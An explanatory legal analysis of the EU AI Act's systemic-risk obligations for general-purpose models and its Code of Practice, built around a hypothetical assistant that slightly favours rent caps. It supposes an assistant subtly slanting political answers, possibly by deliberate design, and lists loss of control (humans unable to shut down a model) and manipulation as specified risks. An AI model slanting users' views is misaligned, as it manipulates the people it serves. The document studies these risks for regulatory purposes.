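# Societal-scale effects in the EU AI Act's systemic-risk obligations for general-purpose models

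## What are the systemic-risk rules, and what is a societal-scale effect?

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Most of it covers AI systems, which are finished products such as a tool that sorts job applications, with stricter rules for more sensitive uses. Chapter V covers the models on which those products are built. Companies that place the most advanced models on the EU market must assess and reduce "systemic risk", which the Act defines partly by negative effects on society as a whole. It is unclear whether this duty covers changes in public opinion, elections or markets that result from millions of ordinary uses, none of which would be concerning on its own.

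In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, published as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The amendments gave businesses more time to comply with the rules on high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or border control. The postponement covers only those rules, as the law firm White & Case explains in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Articles 51 to 55, which contain the core of the systemic-risk rules, did not change.

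### Which models the rules cover

The European Commission's online text of *Article 3* defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products. The large language models behind chatbots are the standard example. According to the Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become an AI system.

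A provider is whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name, whether for money or free of charge. This includes an American company that sells access to EU customers over the internet. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a firm that adapts somebody else's model takes on a provider's obligations only if its modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. The duties therefore apply to a fairly small number of developers, not to the thousands of businesses that build on their models.

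Only some general-purpose models fall into the systemic-risk class. The European Commission's online text of *Article 51* sets out two routes into it. One is for models with "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. Capability is hard to measure directly, so the Act uses training computation as a stand-in. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic calculations such as additions and multiplications. That is a hundred times the 10^23 operations that the Commission uses as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose. The Commission can change the 10^25 figure as the technology develops.

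The other route is a decision by the Commission, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission may designate a model that has capabilities "or an impact" equivalent to those of the most advanced models, even if its training computation was below the threshold.

A provider whose model crosses the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, and may argue at the same time that the model poses no systemic risk. The extra duties apply from the moment the model crosses the threshold and end if the Commission accepts that argument. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) defends this exemption, arguing that capability alone should not determine whether a model poses systemic risk, because a very capable model with near-perfect safeguards might pose none.

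Training computation is an awkward criterion for effects on society because it doesn't measure how many people use a model. Hacker and colleagues object that the threshold may miss smaller models that are embedded in important infrastructure, while it catches models that took a lot of computation to train but that hardly anybody has adopted. The designation route answers part of this objection, since the "impact" criterion lets the Commission designate a smaller model with a huge audience, but the Commission has to choose to do so.

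### The four duties

Article 55(1) adds four duties to the documentation and copyright rules that apply to general-purpose models at large. In the marked-up version of the Act in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a provider of a model in the systemic-risk class must:

- (a) evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art protocols and tools, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave;
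- (b) "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources";
- (c) keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers;
- (d) protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

Point (b) matters most for effects on society. It covers risks that may stem from a model's development, release or use, and use includes what happens after millions of people have started to rely on the model. The scope of the duty depends on how the Act defines systemic risk in Article 3(65).

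Point (c) is less useful for societal-scale effects. The Act defines a serious incident by its outcome: a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A gradual drift in public opinion has no specific date on which anyone could report it, and it fits none of these outcomes unless it also involves a breach of fundamental-rights obligations.

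The duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, up to 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply for those models.

### What the Code of Practice changes

Four short paragraphs of law give engineers very little practical guidance, so the Act has the AI Office encourage codes of practice that fill in the detail. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice appeared on 10 July 2025 and has three chapters. The Safety and Security Chapter (hereafter the Code) concerns only the few providers of the most advanced models.

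Signing the Code is voluntary. Under Article 55(2), a provider may rely on a code to show that it meets its four duties, until a European harmonised standard takes over that role. The European Commission and the AI Board, where the member states sit, have confirmed that the Code is adequate for this purpose. A provider that does not sign is still bound by Article 55 and has to show "alternative adequate means" of compliance, which the Commission then assesses. By 1 August 2025, OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic had signed and Meta had declined, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025).

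According to recital 41 of the 2026 amending law (recitals are the explanatory paragraphs that open an EU law), codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and "do not grant a presumption of conformity", which would mean that authorities start from the assumption that a provider complies with the Act. This contradicts Hacker and colleagues, who write that providers who sign and follow the Code enjoy that presumption. Under Article 55(2), the presumption comes from harmonised standards. The amending law, as published in the Official Journal of the European Union, also deletes the Commission's power to approve a code formally and give it general validity across the EU.

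Signing the Code still has practical advantages. In *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission promised signatories that its enforcement would focus on whether they keep to the Code. The Commission must also take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine.

Because the Code has limited standing, a company's duties under Article 55 stay the same even if the Code requires little about some societal effect. A signatory that followed every measure in the Code could in principle still fail to comply with the Act, and a company outside the Code cannot show that it complies solely by pointing out that the Code doesn't cover an effect. The Code also cannot create a legal duty that the Act lacks. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle authoritatively what the Act requires.

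### An assistant that leans slightly

A societal-scale effect is a change in a population, an institution or a market that many uses of a model together cause, whether or not any single use is harmful. The term does not come from the Act. It is broader than "systemic risk", and some societal-scale effects may well fall outside the Act's definition of that risk.

Suppose a company runs an AI assistant with 40 million monthly users in the EU. The company also developed the underlying model, which is in the systemic-risk class and came onto the market in 2026, so all four duties apply. On one policy question, whether cities should cap rents, the assistant leans slightly in favour. It tends to put the arguments for a cap first and give them an extra sentence, and it is slightly more likely to write that a cap "protects tenants" than that it "discourages building". No answer contains a falsehood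 or breaks a law or the company's own rules. The example works whether the lean is a by-product of the training data or a deliberate choice.

The assistant also has too few users to meet the Digital Services Act (DSA) threshold of 45 million monthly users in the EU. The DSA is the EU law that requires very large online platforms and search engines to assess their own systemic risks.

### Sums, collective harms and cascades

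The lean could matter simply because small effects add up across many users. Suppose that 2 million of the 40 million users ask about rent caps in a year, and that the framing moves one in 200 of them from opposing a cap to supporting it. Then 10,000 people have changed their minds. (These numbers are invented, and the true rate could be zero.) That would usually be too few votes to change the result of a national election, but it might be enough to decide a city referendum. The total effect is the number of people exposed multiplied by the average change per person, so estimating it requires decent figures for both.

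Hacker and colleagues collected definitions of systemic risk from finance, nuclear safety and the study of complex systems. They distinguish simple aggregation from collective harms, which exceed the sum of individual harms because a social or institutional function has stopped working. For example, a debate about rents works partly because people bring different arguments to it. If millions of them have met the same framing, the range of arguments may narrow, and the debate gets worse even for residents who have never used the assistant. Counting changed minds would miss this harm, which is also much harder to demonstrate. A sceptic could fairly ask how anyone would tell a narrowed debate from an ordinary consensus.

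A cascade starts from one event. The classic cases are financial, such as the bank runs of the 1930s, when local failures spread through the financial system. Hacker and colleagues cite the legal scholar Steven Schwarcz, who describes how losses accumulate when a single trigger damages one institution or market, which then passes the damage on to the next. In the rent example, a newspaper might discover the lean a week before the referendum. The losing side could then reject the result, leaving the city council unable to act on it, and suspicion could spread to the next vote, even if the lean itself swayed almost nobody. The size of the trigger does not reliably predict the size of the damage in a cascade, so the useful evidence is about how tightly the institutions depend on each other.

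The AI Act has its own definition of systemic risk, so the financial meaning of "systemic" cannot decide whether a sum of small effects qualifies. That meaning still affects how people read the text. Readers who know it will recognise a cascade as systemic but may doubt that such a sum is.

### One model, or AI in general

Many of the harms people fear from AI do not come from any one model. Hacker and colleagues distinguish failures that spread from a single, widely adopted model from failures that several models share. Their example of the first is a leading language model whose biased outputs affect hiring, lending and content moderation at the same time. For the second, they describe institutions that act alike because their models learned from similar data, which makes markets more volatile in times of stress.

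A useful test of whether an effect is attributable to a model is to ask whether it would persist if the model were withdrawn. If only one assistant favours rent caps, withdrawing it would remove the lean, so the effect is attributable to that model. If three rival assistants learned from much the same text and lean the same way, its users would switch to one of them and opinion would hardly change. Each provider could then truthfully call its own contribution small. Providers could say the same about a fall in junior hiring after companies have adopted a dozen different AI products.

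This separation matters because the law puts its duties on individual providers. Article 55(1)(b) does refer to the use of general-purpose AI "models", and the plural could be read to mean that each provider must consider shared effects too. But it may equally well just match "providers" at the start of Article 55(1).

### Why testing single conversations would miss the lean

A hypothetical tester opens one conversation about rents and checks the reply for anything false, illegal or against the company's policy. The tester finds nothing, so the reply passes, and so does the next one.

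Reading more conversations in the same way does not help. Suppose a test fails any conversation whose expected harm, *h*, is above some threshold, *t*. If *h* is below *t*, every conversation passes. The test does not account for the number of users, so the verdict is the same for a hundred conversations as for a hundred million, even though the total harm, *N* × *h* for *N* conversations, is a million times larger in the second case.

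A tester could add a check for balance, but one reply would reveal almost nothing, because even a perfectly neutral assistant has to put one side first. Suppose a neutral assistant would lead with the case for a rent cap in 50% of its answers and the tested assistant does so in 55%. To detect this difference with conventional statistical settings (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching a real difference), the tester would need roughly 780 answers to the same question, and would first have to think of asking about rents. Those answers could show that the text favors one side. Whether this changes what readers believe depends on who asks, how far they trust the reply and what else they read.

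## Does the Act's definition cover effects that add up from ordinary use?

A provider has to look for something like the rent-cap lean only if the lean could be a "systemic risk" as Article 3(65) defines the term. The July 2026 amendments left that definition unchanged, as the marked-up Act from Osborne Clarke (2026) shows. It is one long sentence. In the European Commission's online text, a systemic risk must:

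- be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models";
- have "a significant impact on the Union market";
- have that impact because of the models' "reach", or because of "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on fundamental rights, safety, public health, public security or "the society as a whole";
- be something "that can be propagated at scale across the value chain".

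The phrase about capabilities concerns where a risk comes from, the phrases about the market and reach concern its size, and the phrase about the value chain concerns how it spreads. A risk must meet all three conditions, but it can meet the one on size through either reach or negative effects. A huge audience can therefore help show that an effect is large, but the risk must still be linked to the model's capabilities.

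The Act's definition of systemic risk doesn't require that anyone misuse the model, that any single answer be harmful, or that a particular event set off the harm. Article 3(2) defines risk as the combination of a harm's likelihood and severity, and leaves open whether to count harm per conversation or across a population. The duty in Article 55 concerns risks "at Union level", which favours counting across the population. Foreseeable effects count as well as actual ones, so a provider can't wait for harm to occur before addressing the risk.

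The definition still requires a harm, though. Newspapers and relatives often change people's minds about rent caps, and few would call each changed mind a harm. Anyone arguing that the definition covers the lean would have to point to a different harm, such as one company's product tipping a referendum or narrowing public debate.

### What "specific" could mean

The term "high-impact capabilities" is misleading because Article 3(64) defines it by how a model compares with the most advanced models, not by how many people the model affects. A systemic risk must be "specific to" these capabilities, so whether the definition covers effects that add up from ordinary use depends largely on how close that link must be. Hacker and colleagues distinguish three readings of "specific".

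Under what could be called the *category reading*, a risk counts as systemic only if its whole type is unique to the most advanced models. Hardly any type of risk meets that condition. Older models can already help someone run a disinformation campaign or a cyberattack, so this reading would exclude most of the risks people associate with the Act.

On the *level reading*, a risk can be of an old type as long as it is significantly greater at the frontier. Hacker and colleagues give the example of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An older model may help a would-be attacker a little, and a frontier model much more. If *R* is the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity, the risk is specific when *R* is clearly higher for the most advanced models than for less advanced ones. If *R* is about the same for both, the risk is not systemic, however high *R* is.

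On the *any-capability reading*, the risk need only come from something frontier models can do, such as writing text or making images, even if weaker models can do it too. This reading would cover large-scale discrimination and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact).

Hacker and colleagues would prefer a wider rule, but they conclude that the level reading prevails. Their arguments from the Act itself are good. Article 3(2) defines risk as a matter of degree, which fits the level reading much better than the category reading. Article 51 ties high-impact capabilities to benchmarks and training computation, which would make little sense if the mere ability to produce text were enough.

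Their argument from the Code is weaker. The Code's list of relevant capabilities is indeed narrow, with entries such as cyber offence, but a voluntary code can't settle the meaning of the law that it helps companies to follow. Signatories accept this themselves. In a recital of the Code, available on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they agree to resolve doubts about its risk appendix in the light of Article 3(65). (The institute is a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI and keeps an online copy of the Act.)

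### What the Commission's Guidelines support

Hacker and colleagues also rely on paragraphs 34 and 35 of the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). They read the Commission as assuming that high-impact capabilities are specific or unique to the most advanced models and don't include generic generative techniques.

The two paragraphs deal with a provider whose model has crossed the computation threshold and who wants to argue that it doesn't belong in the systemic-risk class. The provider may show that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, and the Commission accepts this kind of argument because systemic risks are "specific to" those capabilities. The provider should supply actual or forecast benchmark results, and the Commission strongly advises adding details such as the number of parameters and the training techniques.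 Neither paragraph mentions ordinary text or image generation, or states that a high-impact capability must be unique to the frontier.

The paragraphs still count against the any-capability reading, because if writing fluent text were a high-impact capability, low benchmark scores would not show that a model lacked such capabilities, and the procedure would be pointless. They don't help decide between the category reading and the level reading, because they concern which models belong in the class, not which risks the provider of such a model must then assess. Paragraph 25 introduces the term "systemic risk" but only repeats the definition.

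The later paragraph 40 matters more for effects on society. In it, the Commission says that safeguards are not grounds for removing a model from the class. It reasons that the model still poses systemic risks and that the safeguards are part of how the provider handles them. Hacker and colleagues had argued the opposite about a model with near-perfect safeguards. Under the Commission's position, if a political lean did count as a systemic risk, a company could not leave the class by promising to train it away.

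In paragraph 38 the Commission declines to treat "most advanced" as a fixed level, so the standard rises as models improve. Hacker and colleagues call this a "moving target problem", because an older model can lose its classification while its risks and users stay the same. This is awkward for effects that take years to build up. Suppose only frontier models are unusually good at changing people's minds in 2027, but cheap models catch up by 2029. On the level reading, persuasion could be a systemic risk in 2027 but not in 2029, when many more people would be talking to persuasive models.

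### Which market?

On its face, the definition covers negative effects on society only if they lead to a significant impact on "the Union market". Hacker and colleagues describe a narrow and a broad reading of this requirement.

The narrow reading limits the market to economic and commercial interests, so a distorted election would matter only as far as it hurt the economy. The Act's origins give this reading some support. The Act grew out of product-safety law, and the EU adopted its rules on general-purpose models under Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets it harmonise national laws for the sake of the internal market.

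The results would be rather arbitrary. The rent-cap lean could clearly affect a market, since a city that adopts a cap changes what landlords earn and perhaps what developers build, although one city's rental market is tiny next to the Union's. The same lean on whether to lower the voting age would have almost no way to affect a market, even though it concerns democracy more directly. Even for a far more persuasive model, whether its effects on opinion counted would depend on the subject.

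Hacker and colleagues prefer the broad reading. They draw on scholarship, going back to the economic historian Karl Polanyi, that treats markets as legal constructions. They argue that the Union market exists within a framework of rights, so serious damage to those rights is damage to the market. They also point out that the Act aims to protect fundamental rights and regulates many uses of AI that have little to do with commerce.

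They admit that the wording doesn't settle the matter, because a provider or regulator still has to show a separate market impact. This is a problem for the broad reading, because the market condition would add nothing if every serious violation of rights automatically counted as a market impact. They also note that the DSA is based on the same treaty article, Article 114, but has no market condition. This is good evidence that Article 114 doesn't require the narrow reading, but it also shows that the legislature could have left the condition out of the AI Act and chose not to.

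The Act's own measure of market impact suggests a reading in between. Annex XIII, which lists criteria for designating models, presumes that a model has a high impact on the internal market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it, with no need to prove an economic loss. The European Commission's *General FAQ* goes further and treats the computation threshold itself as a sign that a model could significantly affect the Union market. If "significant impact on the Union market" means something similar in Article 3(65), the phrase mostly requires wide use and mainly excludes risks from models that few people use. A risk to democracy could then qualify without proof of economic harm. This is only an analogy, because Annex XIII is about models rather than risks.

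### Reach and the value chain

The definition refers to "their reach", where "their" can only sensibly refer to the models. A risk can thus have a significant market impact because the models behind it are widely used, even if it threatens none of the five protected interests. Article 3(2) still requires a risk of some harm, but the harm could be of another kind, such as a financial loss.

The phrase about the value chain is harder to apply to a chatbot. Hacker and colleagues read it as covering risks that pass vertically, from a model into the products that other companies build on it, whereas the DSA concerns risks that spread horizontally among a platform's users. On this reading, a risk would not propagate along the value chain just because 40 million people used one app.

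The assistant could probably still meet the definition. Article 3(68) defines a "downstream provider" broadly enough to include a company that builds a product on its own model, so the assistant is itself part of the value chain. The definition of systemic risk also requires only that the risk "can be" propagated. If the company sells access to its model, a publisher's research tool or a school's homework helper could pick up the same lean.

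A lean that the model picked up in training is passed on to other businesses that use the model, while one that comes from hidden instructions in the company's own app affects only that app. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) describes a gap of this kind. The Act attaches systemic risk to models, but much of the harm appears in finished systems, which can escape close oversight unless they fall into one of the Act's high-risk categories.

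### The case that ordinary use counts

Recital 110 is the best evidence for including effects that add up. According to the European Commission's *Recital 110* page, systemic risks include foreseeable negative effects on democratic processes, and these risks "increase with model capabilities and model reach". Hacker and colleagues cite this sentence in support of the level reading but mention only capabilities. The full sentence lists reach alongside capabilities, and an effect that adds up across users grows with both.

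The recital also lists factors that influence systemic risk, including misuse, reliability and fairness. The last two matter in any everyday use of a model. The recital includes a chain reaction from a single event as one concern among many, so the legislature evidently did not limit systemic risk to the cascades familiar from finance. Carey sees a similar departure from the financial meaning, because many of the risks of general-purpose models come from their contact with society. Carey's examples include the erosion of democratic processes and the reinforcement of inequality.

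Recitals help courts to interpret a law, but they can't override its articles. The argument also depends almost entirely on one item in the recital, "democratic processes", because the lean involves no illegal, false or discriminatory content and no disinformation campaign.

Some of the Act's negotiators have also defended a wide scope. In March 2025, a draft of the Code made it voluntary for providers to assess various risks to fundamental rights and democracy. Eight negotiators protested in a letter to Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen, writing that this was "never the intention" of the final deal between the European Parliament and the member states. One of the eight had represented the member states. The other seven were from Parliament and came from four political groups, ranging from the centre-right to the Greens.

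They argued that a model's capability or reach determines only whether it enters the class. Once it does, its provider must assess any risk to the five protected interests, with no need for separate proof that the risk is significant. In their view, the Code's drafters confused the test for entering the class with the content of the duty, and a code of practice can't narrow such essential matters, which only the legislature may decide.

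One of their examples is similar to the rent-cap lean. They warned of damage to Europe's democracy and economy if leading providers were to "adopt more extreme political positions", especially as more people and businesses use AI. The rent-cap lean is much milder but works through the same mechanism.

The letter is limited evidence of what the law means. The negotiators wrote it a year after Parliament had voted on the Act, and a court would give far more weight to the adopted text than to what some of its negotiators later said about it. They also never discuss the words "specific to the high-impact capabilities", which are the main obstacle to their reading. The letter does show that a scope that left out risks to democracy would have surprised several of the negotiators. The final Code came closer to their position, since signatories must at least consider such risks when they look for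 further systemic risks.

### The case that only frontier risks count

The opposing argument is that the definition begins by linking systemic risk to capability, and those words would exclude almost nothing if any capability were enough. Two years earlier, in the Digital Services Act, the same institutions had based a similar duty on audience size. They could have done so again in the AI Act, but they added a condition about capability, and a court would normally assume that they intended it to have some effect.

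Legal certainty is another argument against covering these effects. A provider that faces fines should be able to tell in advance which risks it has to assess. An assistant with 40 million users probably has some effect on how people spell, cook and plan their holidays. Requiring a serious harm excludes those effects, but it leaves every contested political question in every member state, and a provider could never be sure that it had checked enough of them.

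The experts who chaired the drafting of the Safety and Security Chapter share the narrower view. In a statement that the Future of Life Institute reproduces alongside the Code, they describe the link to frontier capabilities as the "core component" of the definition. They had written the chapter assuming that only 5 to 15 providers would have these duties, and feared that hundreds of models would pass the computation threshold within a few years. Among other remedies, they asked the Commission to announce that it would enforce the duties only for risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities".

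They were mainly worried about the number of companies, and were not ruling on elections or political bias. They also asked the Commission to state its interpretation, which they would have had less reason to do if the law had been plain. Still, few people had spent more time on how these duties would work in practice, and their view fits the level reading well, since a risk would qualify if it rises sharply at the frontier but not if any popular model creates it.

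### A model can enter the class through reach

The dispute stems from the Act's drafting. Recital 111, on the European Commission's *Recital 111* page, states that because systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities", a model presents such risks if it has high-impact capabilities *or* a significant impact on the internal market due to its reach. The premise supports only the first criterion, high-impact capabilities.

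In the Future of Life Institute's copy, Annex XIII lists a similarly mixed set of seven criteria that the Commission must take into account before it designates a model. Five describe the model itself, such as its number of parameters, training data and benchmark results. The other two concern reach. One is the presumption about 10,000 business users, and the other is the number of registered end-users, for which the annex gives no figure. Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) studied reach for the Commission's Joint Research Centre in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*.

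Suppose the Commission designates a mediocre chat model with no high-impact capabilities because 60 million Europeans use it. If every systemic risk must be specific to such capabilities, this model poses none, and its provider must assess risks that can't exist. EU courts try to avoid readings that leave a provision without any effect, so this is a serious problem for a strict reading of "specific". And if the provider of the mediocre model does have to examine its influence on elections, it would be odd to excuse the provider of a better model with the same audience.

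A defender of the strict reading could reply that the Commission should never designate such a model. Hacker and colleagues similarly argue that a model belongs in the class only if it actually poses a systemic risk as defined in Article 3(65). This reading makes the Act consistent, but it leaves the reach criteria with little independent effect, except that they could help decide whether to designate a model near the frontier.

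Hacker and colleagues think the real solution is to change the law so that it defines systemic risk without reference to a model's rank. They would then limit Article 55 separately, to models above a certain level of computation or capability, or to companies above a certain size. Such limits could spare small firms or focus enforcement without treating weaker models as harmless. They point to image models well behind the frontier that people have used to make fake nude pictures of real women and girls. The July 2026 amendments did not make this change.

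### The slanted assistant and a more persuasive model

The readings of "specific" give different results for the slanted assistant and for a hypothetical frontier model that has the same slight lean but is much better at changing minds. This second model persuades by finding the argument that suits each reader, without lying or threatening.

| Reading of "specific" | Slanted assistant | More persuasive model with the same lean |
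|---|---|---|
| Category | Excluded, since older models can lean too | Excluded, since older models can persuade too |
| Level, with the same audience for old and new models | Excluded if both move readers about equally | Included if the new model moves readers much more |
| Level, with each model's actual audience | Included if the new model's audience is much larger | Included |
| Any capability | Included | Included |

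"Included" means only that the risk passes the capability test. To meet the Act's definition, it would still have to cause harm, affect the Union market and be able to spread along the value chain.

The level reading needs two rows because it depends on a comparison, and Hacker and colleagues don't specify whether the audience should stay fixed. In the earlier example, 2 million users asked about rent caps and one in 200, or 10,000 people, changed their minds. If the company's previous model would have changed the minds of one in 210, the same audience would have produced about 9,500 changes. The rise is trivial, so the risk is not specific to the frontier.

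But perhaps the previous model was so much less useful that only 100,000 people asked it about rents. It would then have changed about 480 people's minds, and the new model's total is 21 times higher. The lean has hardly changed, but it reaches more people because the new model is better and more widely used.

The hardest question in the definition is probably whether that increase is "specific to" high-impact capabilities. The argument for counting it is that recital 111 describes risks that "result from" high capabilities, and people consult an assistant on politics partly because it answers well. But an assistant's popularity also depends on its price, its marketing and whether it comes preinstalled on a phone. If any growth in the audience were enough, "specific" would again exclude very little. Holding the audience fixed gives the word a clearer function and is probably the safer reading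 of Article 3(65), although it gives little effect to recital 110's references to reach.

The more persuasive model meets the test either way. If it moves one in 40 of the same 2 million users, it changes 50,000 minds, five times as many as before. Its provider could not dismiss the risk by showing that older models leaned just as much, because risk under Article 3(2) depends on the harm. Here the harm depends on the size of the lean multiplied by how strongly readers respond to it. A persuasive model with no lean might move many people in both directions and barely affect a vote, unless somebody used it to campaign.

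For now, providers must make the initial choice among these readings themselves. Carey argues that the Act leaves key decisions about the content of systemic risk to private companies. Enforcement is too recent to have produced much guidance. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Legal scholarship does not offer a single answer either. In the Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026), Christoph Winter, the commentary's general editor, said that many of the most consequential provisions have more than one reasonable interpretation.

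Article 55(1)(b) covers "possible" systemic risks, which limits how freely a provider can choose. On the level reading, whether persuasion is a systemic risk depends on whether the new model moves readers much more than the old one, and a provider can't know this without comparing them. The duty arguably includes making that comparison, even if the risk turns out not to be systemic. A company could object that it would then have to investigate every conceivable effect of its model. A reasonable limit would be to investigate only where there is some reason to expect a rise at the frontier. A provider has such a reason if its new model is noticeably better at argument, but much less reason if the model has only kept the old one's lean.

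## What does the Code of Practice require for risks to society?

The Code gives signatories a procedure for finding a model's systemic risks, analysing them and deciding whether they are acceptable, so they don't have to work out what counts as a systemic risk from Article 3(65) alone. A signatory must complete the full procedure before it places a model on the market, and again when the model or its use changes in certain ways. The procedure includes risks to society, but for most of them the signatory decides for itself whether the risk is systemic, and nearly all the later work depends on that decision.

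### Two routes to a systemic risk

Measure 2.1 of the Code, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces in full, provides two routes by which a risk comes to count as systemic. One is automatic. Appendix 1.4 names four "specified systemic risks", which every signatory must assess:

- attacks or accidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials that a model makes easier or worse;
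- loss of control, where humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation, meaning the "strategic distortion" of beliefs or behaviour by targeting large populations or important decision-makers.

Of the systemic risks the Code specifies, only harmful manipulation directly concerns public opinion, and an accidental slant in everyday answers may not be "strategic", as its definition requires. If it isn't, the slant on rent caps can count only as a systemic risk that the provider identifies itself.

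To find its self-identified risks, a signatory compiles a list of risks that "could stem from the model and be systemic". It analyses their characteristics, such as their nature and sources, and then decides which are systemic. The list must start from the five types of risk in Appendix 1.1, which match the five protected interests in the Act's definition. The appendix also gives examples that signatories "will draw upon", including risks to democratic processes, economic security, non-discrimination, freedom of expression and public mental health, as well as risks from concentration of power and from false or radicalising content.

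A signatory must also take into account general research, what it knows about its own model and similar ones, and any relevant information it has received from the AI Office or the Act's scientific panel.

A signatory has to run the process and consider democracy and the economy as part of it. But the Code doesn't require it to put every example on its list, or to treat every example as a systemic risk. A company could consider democratic processes, conclude that its model poses no systemic risk to them, and still comply with Measure 2.1. The main limit on its judgement is the recital on resolving doubts about the appendix, which also requires good faith.

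### Listing and filtering the lean

The company behind the slanted assistant might list political slant in answers to policy questions as a possible risk to democratic processes, though it would be unlikely to think of listing rent caps specifically. At this stage, the risk only has to be one that "could" be systemic. If researchers had found slants in similar models, the company would have to take their findings into account.

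How serious a risk looks depends largely on how broadly the company describes it. The Code has no rule on how finely to divide risks, so a company could split a large risk into pieces that each look too small to matter. For example, it could divide a model's slant across every contested policy question in 27 member states into entries as narrow as a slant on rents in one city.

Appendix 1.2 then filters these risks by three "essential" characteristics, which repeat the Act's conditions on capabilities, market impact and the value chain. The company could most easily exclude the lean under the capabilities condition. On the level reading with a fixed audience, it would be right to do so if its older models leaned and persuaded just as much. The company could also argue that a mild slant in one product has no significant impact on the Union market.

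The appendix also lists six "contributing" characteristics. A risk may:

- increase with a model's capabilities, or emerge at the frontier;
- increase with its reach;
- materialise rapidly ("high velocity");
- set off other risks or chain reactions;
- be difficult or impossible to reverse;
- have an "asymmetric impact", where a few actors or events can cause disproportionate damage.

The Code doesn't specify how many contributing characteristics a risk needs or how much weight each one has. The other three characteristics are "essential", so a risk that lacks one of them presumably can't make up for it by having several contributing ones. A risk shouldn't be ruled out because it lacks a contributing characteristic.

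The effect of a slant in a model's answers clearly increases with the model's reach. It may also be hard to reverse, because correcting the model doesn't change the minds of people who have already read the old answers, but it isn't fast. Asymmetric impact describes a terrorist with a pathogen much better than an accidental slant, whose effect depends on millions of separate conversations. It fits a deliberate slant somewhat better, since one company's decision would then affect millions of readers.

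### What record must remain

If the company rejects the risk of political slant at the filter, Measure 7.3 still requires its Model Report to describe how it looked for risks of the five types. The measure doesn't expressly require the report to list the rejected risks or explain why they were rejected. The AI Office would find it hard to judge a description that left these out, but a company could argue that a general account of its method is enough.

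Measure 10.1 requires signatories to keep track of "key decisions" in their risk assessment and to provide this information to the AI Office on request. Key decisions plausibly include a decision that a model used by 40 million people poses no systemic risk to democracy. The measure also requires signatories to keep technical documentation for at least ten years, but it doesn't clearly extend that period to the record of decisions.

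If a company decides that political slant isn't a systemic risk, the public may learn nothing about the decision, because signatories have to publish summaries of their reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks.

Some relevant information would reach the AI Office anyway. Under Measure 7.1, every Model Report must describe how people use the model and the principles it is meant to follow. The report must also include the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a user's conversation begins. The AI Office could see any slant the company had written into those instructions, but a slant that came from the training data would not appear there.

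### If the company keeps the risk

If the company instead accepts political slant as a systemic risk, Measure 2.2 requires it to write scenarios of how the harm could occur. It may choose their number and level of detail. One scenario might involve a close referendum on rents, and another a debate that narrows over several years as people keep meeting the same framing.

Measures 3.1 to 3.5 cover the analysis. The company must:

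- gather background information, for example through literature reviews, expert panels or surveys;
- test the model with evaluations that are at least state of the art;
- model the pathways from the model to the harm;
- estimate the probability and severity of the harm;
- monitor the model after release, including inside its own assistant.

The estimate may be qualitative, such as an "unlikely" event with a "high" impact, so the company doesn't need to calculate a number of votes. The evaluations may cover the model's "effects" as well as its capabilities and propensities, so a study of whether readers change their minds would qualify. But the Code joins these items with "and/or", so a company could test only the balance of the text and argue that it had evaluated a propensity. That test would be adequate only if the method suited the risk, which the Code also requires.

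Appendix 3 requires evaluations to be scientifically rigorous, which the glossary illustrates with large enough samples and statistical power. A company therefore should not be able to clear its model after reading a few balanced replies. Independent outside evaluators must normally test the model too. The appendix gives at least 20 business days as a suitable evaluation period for most risks and methods. In that time, evaluators can put thousands of questions to a model, but they cannot see whether its users' opinions drift over a year.

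The company then has to decide whether the risk is acceptable. Under Measure 4.1, signatories normally do this with measurable risk tiers. They must define the tiers in terms of model capabilities, though they may add other measures. They must also include at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. A tier for cyber offence might describe an attack that a model could carry out without human help. Tiers are poorly suited to political slant because it isn't a capability.

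For risks that a company identifies itself, the Code allows "other appropriate" criteria where risk tiers are unsuitable. For example, a company might accept slant in its assistant's answers if the assistant leads with each side of a contested question 47% to 53% of the time. An assistant that leads with the case for rent caps 55% of the time would fail, and the company would have to reduce the risk before going ahead. If the company had chosen a range of 40% to 60%, the same assistant would have passed. The company must justify its criteria in its Framework and leave a safety margin for errors, but no outside body sets the range in advance.

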